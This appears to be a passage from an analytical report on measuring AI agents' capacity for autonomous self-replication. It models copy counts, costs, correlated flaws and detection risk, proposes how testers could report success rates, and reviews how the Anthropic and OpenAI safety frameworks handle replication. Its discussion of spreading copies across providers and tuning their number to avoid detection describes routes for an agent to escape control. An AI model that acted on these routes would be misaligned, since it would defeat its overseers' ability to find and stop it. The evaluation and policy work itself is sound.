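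A serious objection to using pass@1 for uncheckable subtasks is that it may miss what a group of copies could achieve. If each copy has an independent 2% chance of lasting long enough, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 200 copies will. A tester who examined one copy at a time would report a 2% success rate.

But the group also has to pay for the copies that fail. In the example with 1,010 copies, renting the cheaper type of machine for each copy until it is lost would cost roughly $0.9 million to $1.8 million over 30 weeks. *On the Loose* describes the cost of computation as the only built-in limit on endless copying. An agent would need a large supply of money or computing power before it could use this method to find a safe arrangement. Hijacking machines would avoid the rent, but each one would require another successful break-in.

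Copies of one model also tend to make the same choices. If there is a 50% chance that they all share a flaw that will expose them, the chance that at least one survives is at most 50%, whether there are 200 copies or 20,000. Selection works only if the copies differ, and identical weights make them more alike. Using different providers, identities and software would help, but an agent that doesn't know what exposes it can't be sure it has varied the right things.

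Failed copies can also endanger the others. Suppose again that each copy has a 2% chance of lasting, and that each failed copy has a 1% chance of setting off a search that finds all the rest. Each copy then has a 0.9902 chance of setting off no search, and a 0.9702 chance of failing without setting one off. If N copies start, the chance that at least one lasts and no search begins is 0.9902^N − 0.9702^N.

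With 200 copies, the chance of success falls from 98% to 14%. The chance is highest, at 39%, with about 55 copies. These figures depend on the assumed 1% chance of alarm, but for any fixed chance of alarm, adding copies beyond some point makes success less likely.

OpenAI and Anthropic ran such searches after the Hugging Face break-in, but each company reviewed only its own tests. No single defender could search every cloud provider in the same way. *On the Loose* predicts that groups of agents will spread across dozens of providers, which would make them much harder to dismantle. Selection among copies is therefore most plausible for an agent that already has plenty of computing power and can keep its copies separate. The uncheckable subtasks remain a barrier for an agent trying to establish its first few copies.

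### What testers could report

Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt. It accepts 80% of its successes, mistakenly accepts 20% of its failures, and stops at the first result it accepts. The table compares different ways of reporting this agent's results when it may make up to ten attempts.

| Measure | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 20% | The benefit of retrying |
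| Pass@10 | 89% | Whether the agent can tell which attempt worked |
| Success on the attempt the agent selects | 49% | Whether it lacked a success or chose badly |
| Accuracy of self-assessment | Accepts 80% of successes and 20% of failures | How often the agent succeeds |
| Terminal failures, if 5% of all attempts end in one | Lowers success on the selected attempt to 44% | How the rate would change with a different provider |

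Pass@1 is less than half the agent's usable success rate, and pass@10 is about twice that rate. Reporting both would give a wide range. Success on the selected attempt is closest to what the agent would achieve alone, so it is the best single headline figure.

To measure how well an agent does by retrying when it must judge its own success, testers have to withhold the official score and let the agent decide when to stop. METR's proposal to give the agent ten times the budget does this. The result can exceed pass@10, because the agent can learn from its earlier failures, which it can't do across ten separate runs. Testers should also state whether the agent was told between attempts if it had succeeded, since a system that reports each wrong answer makes success much easier to recognise.

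Self-assessment is worth reporting separately because if an agent often succeeds but chooses badly among its attempts, a better verifier could quickly raise its usable ability, even if the underlying model stayed the same. A developer who relied on the low score for its selected attempts would then have a thin safety margin.

Failures that prevent further attempts are harder to test. A simulated provider would have to keep a record of the agent between attempts, apply stricter checks after odd applications, and sometimes close the account permanently. Testers would also have to guess how strict real providers are, so they could report results for several levels of strictness.

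The figures in the table assume that the agent has the same chance of success on every task. If evaluators published the number of successes and runs for each task, readers could see whether failures cluster on a few tasks and calculate pass@k for the number of attempts they consider realistic.

### How company policies treat replication

Anthropic and OpenAI once treated autonomous replication as an ability that would require safeguards, but both have since reduced its role. In Palisade's account of the change at Anthropic, early versions of the company's policy made replication a trigger for ASL-3, a stricter set of security and deployment measures. Version 2.0, in October 2024, made it a "checkpoint" that did not by itself require those measures, and version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped it from the thresholds. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the most successful model in Palisade's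 tests, that month.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds, none of which explicitly covers autonomous replication. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one the automation of research.

Replication could still matter under the misalignment threshold, which covers systems that could carry out sabotage that greatly and irreversibly raises the odds of a later catastrophe. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that this will not happen. While the risk is merely plausible, the argument may rely heavily on the limits of the model's abilities. As the risk grows, Anthropic expects the argument to need other support, such as monitoring, restrictions on the model and evidence about its behaviour.

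That case could include an assessment showing that models cannot carry out irreversible sabotage, which Anthropic says would generally have to go unnoticed. This makes subtasks whose success an agent cannot check more important, and retrying helps little on those. But a developer may run thousands of instances of a model, and each could make a first attempt, so a low success rate for one instance would not be enough.

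OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a lower category in 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas: biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that replication became a research category, which covers emerging risks that researchers do not yet understand well or cannot test adequately. Palisade notes that replication therefore no longer holds up a model's release.

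The cybersecurity category still covers part of the problem, because an agent has to break into machines to take them over. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the framework's critical threshold for cybersecurity. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting the framework that month, so the categories may change again.

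OpenAI's separate Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, comes closer to covering replication. It sets three tiers for loss of control. Examples for the highest tier include acquiring resources and expanding capacity "against active countermeasures", and avoiding detection while carrying out detailed plans with many steps. OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they cover the risks of AI self-improvement.

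Neither company specifies in its thresholds how many attempts an agent may make for a success to count. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's lower two tiers for loss of control refer to models that "reliably" complete complex tasks or "reliably" evade detection. Reliability is a sensible standard for evading detection, where one failure may end the attempt, but it is too lenient for installing a copy on a new server, where an agent that fails nine times out of ten could still succeed within a day.
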